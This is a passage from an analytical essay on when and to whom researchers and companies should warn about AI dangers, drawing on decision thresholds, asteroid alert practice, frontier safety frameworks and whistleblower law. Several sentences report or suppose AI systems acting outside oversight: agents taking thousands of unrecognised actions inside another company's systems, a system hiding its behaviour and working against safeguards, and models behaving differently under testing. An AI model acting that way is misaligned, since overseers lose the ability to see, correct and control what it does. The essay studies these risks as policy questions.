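Events in 2026 also count against it. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril" (*Researchers Leave OpenAI, Anthropic With Dire Warnings*, Entrepreneur, 2026). In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from the same company with another warning. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.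 The earlier warning had not stopped people from listening to the later one, though they may not act on it.

### When everyone waits for someone else

A group can also fail because each member leaves the warning to the others. Suppose ten people are all certain of a danger, and each would gain twice as much from preventing it as she would lose by giving the warning. Any of them would warn if she were alone, but in a group each can hope that somebody else will take the loss. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this situation the *volunteer's dilemma* in 1985.

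Let r be the personal cost of warning divided by the personal benefit of preventing the danger. If everyone reasons in the same way, each of N people stays silent with probability r^(1/(N − 1)), which makes speaking and staying silent equally attractive. The chance that nobody warns is then r^(N/(N − 1)), which rises as witnesses are added, even though all of them know the truth. With r at one half, it is 25% for two people and 46% for ten.

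People may also lose the ability to tell that something is wrong. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) models a group whose members want one another's approval. Each member first decides whether to maintain her ability to judge established practice for herself. Later, if something new happens, she decides whether to act on what she sees. Questioning a procedure that still seems to work can look like opposition, so members may stop checking even if nobody in the group is hostile to criticism. If such a group raises no warning, it may be only because nobody checked.

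Approval rules can have the same effect. If ten managers must all agree before a company issues a warning, and each independently recognizes 93% of dangerous models, the company will warn about only 48% of them. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the least worried person decides. They compare it to the veto in the United Nations Security Council.

A group can raise premature alarms when signs are weak and scattered, because each person sees something different and somebody is likely to overreact. The same group can miss an obvious danger that everyone has seen, because each person can assume that somebody else has reported it. A company could reduce this second risk by naming one person who must report a given sign, even if others also know of it.

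### What a warning costs the warner

Until now the researcher has counted only the costs to everyone. But a warning might also cost her a job, shares or the respect of colleagues, while silence would usually cost her little. Let k be the weight she gives to her personal loss, measured in the same units as the harm to everyone. Warning then costs C + k in her eyes, and silence still costs pL on average, so she will

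*warn when p > (C + k)/L*

In the running example, a personal loss equivalent to 30 units raises the warner's threshold from 2% to 5%. For someone who gains from a warning, k is negative. If attention or a better market position is worth 15 units to the warner, the threshold drops to 0.5%. If it is worth 20 or more, the warner will raise the alarm whatever the evidence.

The threshold that is best for everyone excludes most of k. If the researcher forfeits shares, for example, the company's other owners gain roughly what she loses. She can test whether her own interests are affecting her threshold by asking what she would recommend to a colleague who had nothing to gain or lose. Legal protection for warners would lower k for those who cannot set their own interests aside.

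Coxon's resignation shows how hard it can be to read a warner's motives. He left two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*, which draws on an interview in Mills's (2026) Axios article *Scoop*. He gave up the shares while Anthropic was preparing to go public, and said he did not want to make the company more valuable if he no longer believed in what it was building. But he kept stock from his earlier job at OpenAI, and his post won him a very large audience.

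Someone who only wanted attention could have waited two months and kept the shares, so the sacrifice is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right. NDTV reports that he had not seen Anthropic sacrifice safety to beat its competitors, but feared what the pressure of the race would lead to. An audience should judge that forecast on the reasons he gave for it, and treat the lost shares mainly as evidence against the charge that he was motivated by money.

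What people stand to lose by warning also affects which warnings the public hears. Suppose ten researchers all put the probability of danger at 4%. Nine of them would lose 30 units by speaking, so their thresholds are 5% and they stay silent. The tenth would lose nothing, so she warns. Outsiders might conclude that the other nine disagree with her, even though all ten agree on the probability.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's view, which had not happened after earlier resignations. One of them was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, though he called the risk from present models low, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). Either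 speaking out was less risky for Anthropic staff than outsiders had assumed, or it became less risky once Coxon had gone first.

Companies may have the opposite incentive. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) observes that AI companies have warned for years that their technology could become extraordinarily dangerous while their business grew enormously. A company that gives such a warning also advertises how powerful its product is, and a large company may find any resulting rules easier to meet than a small rival would. These interests don't make the warning false, but if a company would have given the same warning about a harmless model, its warning is no evidence of danger, and the audience has to look at the tests behind it.

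### When the audience has a different threshold

An honest warner with no personal stake may still disagree with her audience about when a warning is justified. Suppose a shepherd's cost-loss ratio is 1:100 and his neighbours' is 1:10, because they have to run to his aid and own few of the sheep. He wants help whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%, but they want to come only when it is above 10%.

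Suppose that in one year the shepherd hears 100 faint noises, each with a 3% chance of being a wolf, and 10 loud ones, each with a 40% chance. If he shouts "wolf" at every noise, he raises 110 alarms for an expected 7 wolves. An alarm then has an average 6.4% chance of being real, which is below the neighbours' threshold, so it makes sense for them to ignore every alarm. If he shouted only at the loud noises, they would come every time and drive off about four wolves. By using his own threshold, he loses their help even when the chance of a wolf is well above their threshold.

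He could exaggerate somewhat and the neighbours would still do well to come. If he added up to 42 of the faint noises to the loud ones, the average chance of a wolf would stay just above 10%. But the neighbours would make as many as 42 trips that they would have refused if they had known the odds. He could avoid the conflict by telling them how likely a wolf is each time and letting them decide. The researcher has the same problem if her threshold is 2% and her company's board would act only at 20%. If she said only that the model is dangerous, the board would not know which threshold the risk had passed.

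Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared advice with probabilities in a forecasting game. In each of 100 rounds, 240 students chose whether to pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. They knew that the chance of a loss averaged 50%. For half of the students, protection cost 75 tokens, so they should have bought it only if the chance of a loss was above 75%. Students saw either the exact chance for each round, advice to pay or take the risk, both, or neither. The table shows how often those with the 75-token price made the better choice.

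| Forecast | Took the risk when that was better | Paid for protection when that was better |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 22% |
| Advice only | 86% | 62% |
| Probability only | 81% | 88% |
| Both | 83% | 82% |

Advice worked best when it told people to do what they would have done anyway, but probabilities worked much better when the forecast called for a change, as a warning does. The pattern also held when protection cost 25 tokens, even though students then usually paid for it and the change was to take the risk.

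Forecasts that turned out wrong made students less likely to follow the next call for a change. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, each wrong forecast lowered the odds by about 9% for students who saw only advice and about 5% for those who saw probabilities. In a second study with 118 students, Bolton and Katok explained to some of them how the advice was calculated. The explanation slightly reduced the effect of wrong forecasts but did not significantly increase how often students followed the advice.

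The game leaves out the shepherd's problem, because the advice always used the student's own costs. Bolton and Katok acknowledge that advice can suit one user and not another, and that they did not study this. Probabilities might have an even larger advantage when users' costs differ. But losses in the game were common and students saw the result of every round, so they could learn what a stated probability meant in a way that nobody can with catastrophes.

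### Companies that compete and share the danger

If an AI company bears all 20 units of loss from a false alarm but counts only its own 100 of the 1,000 units of loss from a catastrophe, its threshold for warning is 20% instead of 2%.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this gap. Each company gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds. One company slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. In Gan's illustrative figures, three competing companies get through the dangerous period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, while a common rule would stretch it to 69 months.

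Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleaker result that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when companies deploy. In his model, two rivals race to deploy a system that could ruin them both, and the loser of the race gets almost nothing. Each company suffers the catastrophe whether it or its rival caused it, so the loss cancels out when a company compares going first with going second. Tan predicts that even smaller disasters would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything.

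If Tan is right, persuading a company that the catastrophe would be ten times worse would not change its decision. The researcher would do better to warn a body that can change the payoffs for all companies. Tan suggests making companies liable for the harm or requiring the winner to share the prize. His conclusion depends on a company being unable to make itself safer by waiting. If a delay gave it time to repair the model, or if its rival would slow down too, the loss would no longer cancel out. Tan cites an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which companies choose before the race begins, and cooperation can last if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Governments can also reason like Tan's companies. Axios quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the United States can't pause because China won't.

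Companies may also receive warnings from their own tests. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, considers two companies that each have a private early-warning system. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, in which both companies set their thresholds too high because they fear losing their place in the race, and so fail to act together even after a compelling warning.

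The formula with k can illustrate a simple version of this trap. Suppose each company counts falling behind as a cost of 180 units. This brings the total cost of acting alone to 200 units and the threshold to 20%. If both acted, neither would fall behind, and the threshold would be 2%. At a probability of 10%, each company would start the project if it knew the other would too, but neither will start alone.

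Sharing evidence should help, but a company gains if its rival slows down, so the rival may suspect exaggeration. The ICML paper finds that selecting evidence to make a warning look more severe can destroy trust in everything the two companies share. The calculation at the start of this section shows why. Suppose a company runs ten independent tests, each of which flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. It reports one flag and says nothing about the other nine results. A harmless model would produce at least one flag 65% of the time, and a dangerous model almost always would. The likelihood ratio of the report is therefore about 1.5, compared with 8 for a single test chosen in advance. A rival that initially put the probability of danger at 5% should raise it to about 7.5%, whereas a flag from the single test would justify raising it to about 30%.

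According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is almost able to verify the evidence itself. This is a problem for early warnings, because the company furthest ahead is likely to see a new danger first, when its rivals are least able to check it. An outside tester that both companies trust might shorten the delay before a warning becomes credible.

Letting companies watch each other more closely does not always help either. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, describes another model of two firms in a race to disaster. When the firms trust each other very little, they always race to the end. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop at once or race. Faster detection then means that each firm loses less by waiting to see the other stop first, so a moderate increase in transparency can remove the outcome in which both stop early. That outcome returns only when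 detection is fast enough that neither firm gains by waiting.

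## Replacing a single alarm with levels and stated probabilities

The AI researcher can choose whom to tell as well as whether to speak. A false alarm to a colleague wastes an afternoon for both of them, while a false alarm to the public may lead her company to cancel a useful product and make many people worry for nothing. Her warning threshold should therefore depend on the audience, and she can have several thresholds at once.

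### A threshold for each audience

Suppose she can stop after telling a colleague, or go on to tell her managers, then a regulator and finally the public. Each further step costs more if the model is harmless but averts more of the 1,000-unit loss if it is dangerous. Telling her managers costs 20 units, as in the running example, and averts 60% of the loss. The other costs and benefits in the table below are also invented, and each row's figures include those of the rows above it.

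She should take the next step when its extra benefit, weighted by the probability of danger, exceeds its extra cost:

*take the next step when p > extra cost/extra loss averted*

Escalating from a colleague to her managers costs 19 units more and averts 400 units more, so the threshold is 19/400, or 4.8%. The last two columns are based on her using the better test (d′ = 2) on 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous.

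| Audience | Cost of a false alarm | Loss averted | Threshold | Models she reports | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague | 1 | 200 | 0.5% | 590 | 92% |
| Her managers | 20 | 600 | 4.8% | 199 | 79% |
| A regulator | 60 | 800 | 20% | 65 | 55% |
| The public | 150 | 950 | 60% | 16 | 22% |

At the base rate of 5%, she would tell only her managers. If she had to choose between going as far as the regulator and staying silent, her threshold would be 60/800, or 7.5%. It is 20% here because her managers can already avert most of the loss, and the regulator would avert only 200 units more.

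This policy saves about 26,100 units compared with never warning. The best single alarm, which always goes as far as the regulator and is given at 7.5%, would save about 22,600. The levels also keep most false alarms away from the people they would disturb most. She mentions about 541 harmless models to a colleague but only about four of them to the public.

If her managers would ignore her, telling them would avert no more harm than telling a colleague, so she should skip that step. Her threshold for going to the regulator would then fall to 59/600, or 9.8%.

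In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency proposes another audience for warnings, between employer and public. A council of technical leaders from AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials would meet weekly. Its classified assessment would go to one White House official, who could order more tests or an emergency response. A false alarm there would do much less harm than a public one, so companies could report weak signs. The former official recalls that OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions inside the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI did not realize for several days that the agents were its own.

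The council would ask for the most dangerous plausible explanation of the signs, and what to do if it were true. That could help people think of a danger they had overlooked. The official would still need to know how probable the explanation was, because almost any sign is compatible with some disaster.

Each level also needs a clear trigger and an action attached to it. According to Insurance Journal, Cova and his colleagues found little research on how emergency managers set their triggers or how well those triggers work.

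### Who should set the threshold

All these thresholds depend on a judgment about how bad each error is. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists should make that judgment for their audience.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid such judgments. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

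If Rudner is right, a researcher who tells her managers that a model is safe has already weighed a false alarm against a miss. With the running example's costs, she should be at least 98% sure before she says so. If an unwarned catastrophe cost only 100 units, she would need to be only 80% sure.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that no single decision to accept a hypothesis can suit everyone who relies on it. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that a physician might give to children and a veterinarian to pet monkeys. Suppose the batch has a 1% chance of containing live virus, and the physician would accept at most 0.1% and the veterinarian at most 5%. If a scientist declares the batch safe, the physician will use it when she should not, and if he declares it unsafe, the veterinarian will throw away vaccine she should have used. Adopting the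 strictest user's standard would be wrong for everybody else. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report the probability and let each user decide.

Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, and so must still decide when the evidence for that figure is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists don't need to accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his view and conceded that it might be fatal.

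Rudner is right that a judgment remains, but much less depends on it. Suppose the researcher's evidence supports a probability of 5% and she reports 4%. An audience with a threshold of 2% acts either way, so her error does no harm. If the evidence supports 3% and she reports 1%, the same audience stays silent when it should have acted, and loses 10 units on average. She still has to judge how carefully to estimate, especially when the probability is near someone's threshold, but she no longer has to choose the threshold.

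In practice, many people cannot use the probability. In experiments with weather forecasts and buying protection, people often made better decisions when they saw a probability, but they had a clear choice with a known price. Someone who hears that a model has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe may have no idea what to do about it.

In *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* (2015), the philosopher Stephen John uses research on neonicotinoid insecticides to examine what scientists should tell the public. Scientists who speak in public don't know who is listening or how much certainty each listener requires. As Boulicault and Schroeder describe it in *Public Trust in Science* (2021), John's solution is for all scientists to keep to one fixed, high standard. If that standard demands more certainty than a listener would, she can accept whatever scientists assert without studying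 their methods or values. If each scientist set her own standard, a listener who cared more about farm yields than about bees could reasonably distrust an expert who, at 90% certainty, announced that an insecticide was killing bees.

A fixed, high standard makes scientists' public statements dependable, but the public then learns almost nothing from their silence. Boulicault and Schroeder object that a 70% chance that a substance is a serious carcinogen is ample reason to avoid it, yet scientists who followed John's rule could not announce it. In the running example, if the researcher had to be 95% sure before saying that a model was dangerous, she would warn of only about one dangerous model in 39, even with the better test.

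John saw this problem and suggested that scientists could share less certain findings in private or unofficial settings. The table of audiences likewise has a low threshold for colleagues and a high one for the public. But John admits that such channels would be hard to set up, partly because policymakers may confuse scientists' official and unofficial statements. Private warnings also don't help people who never receive them.

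Schroeder proposes letting the public set the standard through a fair democratic process. Scientists could then announce a probable carcinogen early and still demand near-certainty about whether green tea stains teeth. Together, Boulicault and Schroeder recommend democratic standards for research of great practical importance and John's high standard for research of little practical importance. They concede that somebody must first decide whose values count. For a danger that crosses borders, such as AI, it is hard to see which public should set the standard, and a warner cannot wait for a vote in every country.

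Jeffrey's and John's rules are easier to combine than they look. A researcher may be far from sure that a model is dangerous and yet be 95% sure that the chance is above 1%. If she announces only that the chance is above 1%, she meets a high standard of certainty, and a listener whose threshold for acting is 1% learns enough to act. A listener whose threshold is 10% does not learn enough to decide, but is not misled.

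### Asteroids and the 1% rule

Astronomers already combine levels with stated probabilities. They often find asteroids whose paths are too uncertain to rule out a collision with Earth. *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* proposed rating each one from 0 to 10 and always reporting the rating with the date of the close approach. Richard Binzel presented the scale at a workshop in Torino, Italy, in 1999, according to Rayl (2005).

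An asteroid's number on the Torino scale depends on both the probability of a collision and the damage it would do. At level 0, the chance of a collision is effectively zero or the object is too small to matter. Level 1 covers routine discoveries that give the public no cause for concern. NASA notes that the scale ignores the time left before the possible impact. Two asteroids of the same size and probability therefore get the same number even if one would arrive next month and the other in fifty years. This is one reason to report the date along with the number.

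In 2005 astronomers changed the wording of the impact risk scale but not the calculations. Levels 2 to 4, previously described as "meriting concern", were now said to merit attention from astronomers but not necessarily from the public. Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* reports that the new scale calls for public attention only if there is more than a 1% chance of a regionally damaging impact within a decade. The revision gave specialists and the public separate thresholds for the same evidence.

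The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which links observatories around the world, has a simpler rule. It sends a formal notification when the chance of an impact rises above 1%. In early 2025 it applied the rule to the asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile had first observed on 27 December 2024.

| Date | Chance of impact on 22 December 2032 | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | 1.3% | First notification |
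| By 19 February 2025 | 3.1% (NASA), 2.8% (European Space Agency) | Still below 10%, the threshold for a further notification |
| 23 February 2025 | 0.004% | All-clear, sent the next day |

The network's first notice, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), went to the chair of an international group that plans space missions and to the United Nations office for outer space. According to a meeting summary (IAWN, 2025), the network then decided to write again if the probability of impact passed 10%, the agreed threshold for planning on the ground, or dropped below 1%. It would also write if the probability was still above 1% when the asteroid moved out of view around April, because nobody could observe it again until about June 2028.

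CNN (2025) reported that the 3.1% estimate made 2024 YR4 the riskiest asteroid ever detected, ahead of Apophis, a larger asteroid found in 2004 and once given a 2.7% chance of impact. Within days the estimate had fallen to about 1 in 26,000, and IAWN's final notice (2025) ruled out any significant chance of the asteroid hitting Earth in the next century. A small chance that it would hit the Moon remained until February 2026, when observations by the James Webb Space Telescope reduced that chance to zero, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*.

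The European Space Agency had explained in January that an asteroid's impact probability often rises before it falls quickly to zero (ESA, 2025). To see why, suppose the asteroid could pass anywhere in a band 100 times as wide as the Earth, and the Earth lies somewhere in that band. The chance of an impact is 1%. New observations then halve the band. There is a 50% chance that the Earth is still inside it, in which case the chance of an impact rises to 2%. Otherwise it drops to zero. By the time the band is 32 Earths wide with the Earth still inside, the chance is 3.1%, and one more observation may well rule out an impact.

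If a probability is calibrated, new evidence may move it either way but leaves it unchanged on average. For example, a 1% probability might have an equal chance of rising to 2% or falling to zero. This limits how many low-level alerts can reach a higher level. Of all the asteroids that start with a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth, at most 13% can reach 10%, because a tenth of that 13% would hit, which accounts for the whole 1.3%. Similarly, a model that the AI researcher puts at 5% has at most a 25% chance of reaching 20%, her threshold for warning the regulator. Her colleagues and managers should therefore expect most of her low-level alerts never to reach a higher level.

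The January notification counts as a false alarm in the sense used for tornadoes, since no impact will follow. But the astronomers had put the chance of no impact at 98.7%, so the outcome did not contradict them. To judge their probabilities, someone should count how often estimates near 1% and 3% ended in an impact across many such asteroids.

The 1% rule also implies a judgment about costs, because it is the best threshold only if a notification costs about a hundredth of the loss it would avert. The 10% threshold for planning on the ground implies a ratio of about a tenth. A letter to space officials costs very little, which might justify a threshold far below 1%, but one argument against this is that the officials would receive many more letters about asteroids that would almost certainly miss.

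No comparable calculation exists for AI. Astronomers can project an asteroid's path from well-tested laws of motion, and new observations narrow the range of possible paths. NASA and the European Space Agency used different tools, and their estimates differed by only about a tenth. The Forecasting Research Institute chose two groups for their disagreement about AI, and their estimates differed by a factor of about 170. No well-tested law links a suspicious test result to the end of humanity, and companies keep changing their models while people assess them. A model may also behave differently because someone is testing it.

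A Torino Scale for AI would therefore need some other basis for its levels. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) on loss of control over AI proposes five levels of severity, based on what people have observed. Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether people can still reverse the situation. At level 3 several signs may have appeared together, but people can intervene. At level 4 the system may be hiding what it does and working against its safeguards.

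That distinction helps policymakers decide when to act, because delay does the most harm when it removes the chance to correct a mistake. But it is hard to apply, because observers may put a system that conceals its behaviour at level 2 or 3 when it has already reached level 4. The levels also rank how bad a situation is but don't give the probability that it will get worse, so an official could not compare level 3 with a probability threshold of 20%.

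### Alert levels short of the danger

AI companies mostly set their levels by what a model can do, which is easier to check than the risk it poses. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out that risk estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. They call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, and recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for the uncertainty.

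Google DeepMind builds such a margin into its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The company tests its models at intervals, so a model could pass a critical level between tests. It therefore sets a lower *alert threshold*, meant to identify models that may reach the critical level before the next test. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level, and the company sped up its work on safeguards.

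To see how to choose the margin between the alert threshold and the critical level, suppose the critical level is a score of 80, and scores rise between rounds of testing by an average of 10 points, with a standard deviation of 5. If the alert threshold is 65, a model just below it has about a 16% chance of passing 80 before the next test. Lowering the threshold to 60 cuts that chance to about 2%, but the company will more often prepare safeguards earlier than it needs them. More frequent tests would allow a smaller margin.

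An alert that prompts early preparation can have a low threshold, because preparing needlessly does less harm than needlessly cancelling a release. The alert is useful only if it leads to some action in time.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra by acting before it had established the model's capability. On 7 August 2026 it announced that the unreleased model might reach the level of cyber capability that it classes as critical, and that it could not rule this out. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at that level and said that it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. By OpenAI's own classification,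 the August precaution was not a false alarm about the capability, but this does not show whether the capability would have led to a catastrophe.

A company that adds safeguards unless it can rule out a danger accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous models. A company that waits for proof of danger does the reverse. In the running example, suppose the researcher treats every model as dangerous unless she is 95% sure that it is harmless. Her threshold is then a 5% probability of danger, and with the better test she catches 84% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones. The total cost for 1,000 models is about 11,800 units, not far above the minimum of 10,100. If she instead treats every model as harmless unless she is 95% sure that it is dangerous, she has almost no false alarms but catches only 2.6% of dangerous models, and the total cost is about 48,700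 units.

"Cannot rule out" does not specify a probability, however. Taken literally, the phrase sets a threshold of zero, so a company would have to restrict every model. The company needs to state how low the probability of danger must be for the danger to count as ruled out. That figure can be lower for a measure that is easy to reverse, such as tighter security inside the company, than for a permanent ban on release.

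The burden of proof also affects companies' incentives to test. A company that may release a model until somebody proves it dangerous can gain by not looking closely, while one that has to show its model is safe gains by developing a test that can clear harmless models. The second company might also be tempted to choose an easy test, though an outside tester could reduce that temptation. Koessler and colleagues warn of a similar problem, that limits on risk may encourage artificially low risk estimates.

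### What the law requires a warner to believe

Legislators have written standards of belief for people who warn about AI, in words rather than percentages. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a danger. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make weapons of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control.

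The employee must reasonably believe that there is a danger, but the catastrophe itself can be unlikely. Suppose the researcher is 60% sure that her model has a fault, and thinks the fault would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe, which makes the overall probability 6%. With 60% confidence in a fault that serious, she has a good argument that she meets the legal standard. But 6% is above her calculated threshold for telling her managers and below her 20% threshold for telling a regulator, so the law may protect a report to the authorities that her own calculation doesn't justify.

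The reverse can also happen. If she is only 20% sure of a fault that would certainly cause a catastrophe, the overall probability of catastrophe is 20%, which reaches her threshold for the regulator. But a court might doubt that she has reasonable cause to believe there is a fault when she thinks there probably isn't one. She could answer that a 20% chance of disaster is itself a substantial danger. The act does not specify how probable a disaster must be to count as a substantial danger, so she cannot be sure this answer would succeed.

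SB 53 also protects reports only when they go to the state attorney general, federal authorities, someone with authority over the employee, or certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect statements to the press. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed the same signs could not rely on it. For the employees it covers, the law reduces the personal risk of giving a warning.

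Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, which employees can use with only a good-faith belief that such a danger exists. Good faith is easier to satisfy than reasonable cause, because an honest belief can rest on weak evidence. The calculated thresholds are likewise lower for a report inside the company than for one to a regulator.

Article 90 of the European Union's AI Act gives a similar role to a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel may send a *qualified alert* to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models. It may do so if it has "reason to suspect" that such a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at Union level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter category, models with systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The European Commission may then investigate, for example by requesting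 documents or evaluating the model.

The low cost of the usual response justifies acting on suspicion, which is a weaker standard than belief. Suppose requesting documents and running extra tests costs 2 units if the model is harmless, and averts a fifth of the 1,000-unit loss if it is dangerous. The threshold is then 2/200, or 1%. If the panel waited until it thought a catastrophe was more likely than not, it would miss nearly every case worth investigating.

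The words "concrete identifiable" exclude some warnings that the calculation would support. The panel might trace a clear route from a model's ability to a disaster and give that disaster a 1% probability. It might also fear, based on how fast AI is improving, that a model has a 5% chance of causing harm in a way nobody can yet describe. An expected-cost model gives the second warning priority, but the panel would find the first much easier to justify under Article 90. The requirement gives investigators something to check and screens out untestable alarms. It also leaves the panel without a clear basis for warning of a danger it considers likely enough to matter but cannot yet identify.

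## Checking a threshold against past warnings

A warner whose past warnings were mostly false alarms may have a low threshold, which can be the right policy. Or she may greatly overestimate the probability of danger.

A cautious researcher and an alarmist can have identical records. Suppose both use the better test (d′ = 2) on 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous. The cautious researcher estimates probabilities correctly and warns when the chance of danger is at least 2%. The alarmist sets her threshold at 20%, but she overestimates the odds of danger about twelvefold, so she takes a 2% chance for 20%. They warn about the same 330 or so models, and 14% of their warnings are correct. Counting false alarms therefore can't distinguish them, but comparing their stated probabilities could. For the models they warned about, the cautious researcher's probabilities would average 14% and the alarmist's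 about 51%.

### How many false alarms discredit a warner

Suppose a warner puts the chance of disaster at 10% for each warning, and a critic puts it at 1%. The critic then gives a 99% probability to no disaster, and the warner gives it 90%. Each warning that passes without a disaster therefore favours the critic by a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. After n independent warnings without a disaster, the ratio is 1.1ⁿ. For the ratio to reach 20 to 1, n must be at least ln(20)/ln(1.1), which is 31.4, so it takes 32 warnings.

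The next table repeats the calculation for other claims, always supposing that the truth is a tenth of what the warner says.

| Warner's figure | True figure | Unfulfilled warnings needed to favour the true figure by 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 2 |
| 50% | 5% | 5 |
| 20% | 2% | 15 |
| 10% | 1% | 32 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 65 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 165 |

If someone warns of an AI disaster three times, at 10% each time, and none occurs, her record is only weak evidence against her estimates. An observer who began evenly split between her 10% and a critic's 1% should now give the critic's figure a probability of 57%. If she had said 2% and the critic 0.2%, that probability should be only 51%. Two warnings at 90% with no disaster would be strong evidence against the warner's estimates.

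A single disaster would favour the warner's estimate of 10% over the critic's 1% by 10 to 1, enough to offset the evidence from about 24 false alarms.

Learning this slowly leads to large losses if the warner is wrong. In the running example, a warning about a danger with a true probability of 1% loses 10 units on average, because it costs 20 units and averts 10. By the time 32 false alarms had exposed her, she would have wasted about 320 units. Her audience therefore has to examine her evidence as well as the outcomes of her warnings.

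### Repeated warnings about the same danger

The calculation assumes that the warnings are independent. If ten warnings at 10% all depend on the same unknown fact, so that either all come true or none do, ten failures provide no more evidence than one. The likelihood ratio is then 1.1, compared with 2.6 for ten independent failures.

Warnings about a growing danger are a different case. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient that nobody knows whether 100 mg of an experimental drug is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor repeats the warning for 250 mg and then 500 mg, and the patient is fine each time. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

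Suppose the lethal dose is equally likely to be anywhere up to 2,000 mg. The first dose, 100 mg, then has a 5% chance of killing the patient. If he has survived every earlier dose, the chance rises to 8% at 250 mg, 14% at 500 mg and 33% at 1,000 mg. The patient therefore reasoned badly, and the doctor was right to keep warning him because the risk grew with each dose.

Alexander thinks warnings about AI are of this kind, because each generation of models is more capable than the last. He was answering people who said that safety advocates had worried about smaller models, found them harmless, and moved their worry to bigger ones. His argument is convincing for the dangers he names, such as AI that can hack important systems or help terrorists, since it would be surprising if AI never became able to do these things. It is less convincing for extinction, because safeguards might improve as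 fast as the models do, in which case the risk might not rise with each generation.

He also describes a case where the excuse doesn't apply. "Penny Panic" predicts before every election that a Republican victory will end American democracy. The danger doesn't grow from one election to the next, so her failed predictions should count against her. Suppose a listener thinks the chance is almost zero but gives Penny's estimate of 90% equal weight, and so settles on 45%. After three Republican victories without a dictatorship, the listener's estimate should fall to 0.09%. If Penny had said 2%, the same three elections would hardly have changed the listener's estimate.

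An undated warning provides even less evidence, because it can never be shown to be wrong. Even a dated warning can provide little evidence for years. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly over the period, and a critic gives 1%, one year without extinction shifts the odds towards the critic by about 1%, and the whole decade shifts them by only 10%. A correct warning of extinction could also never be recorded as a hit, because nobody would be left to record it.

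### Scoring a lookout on her whole record

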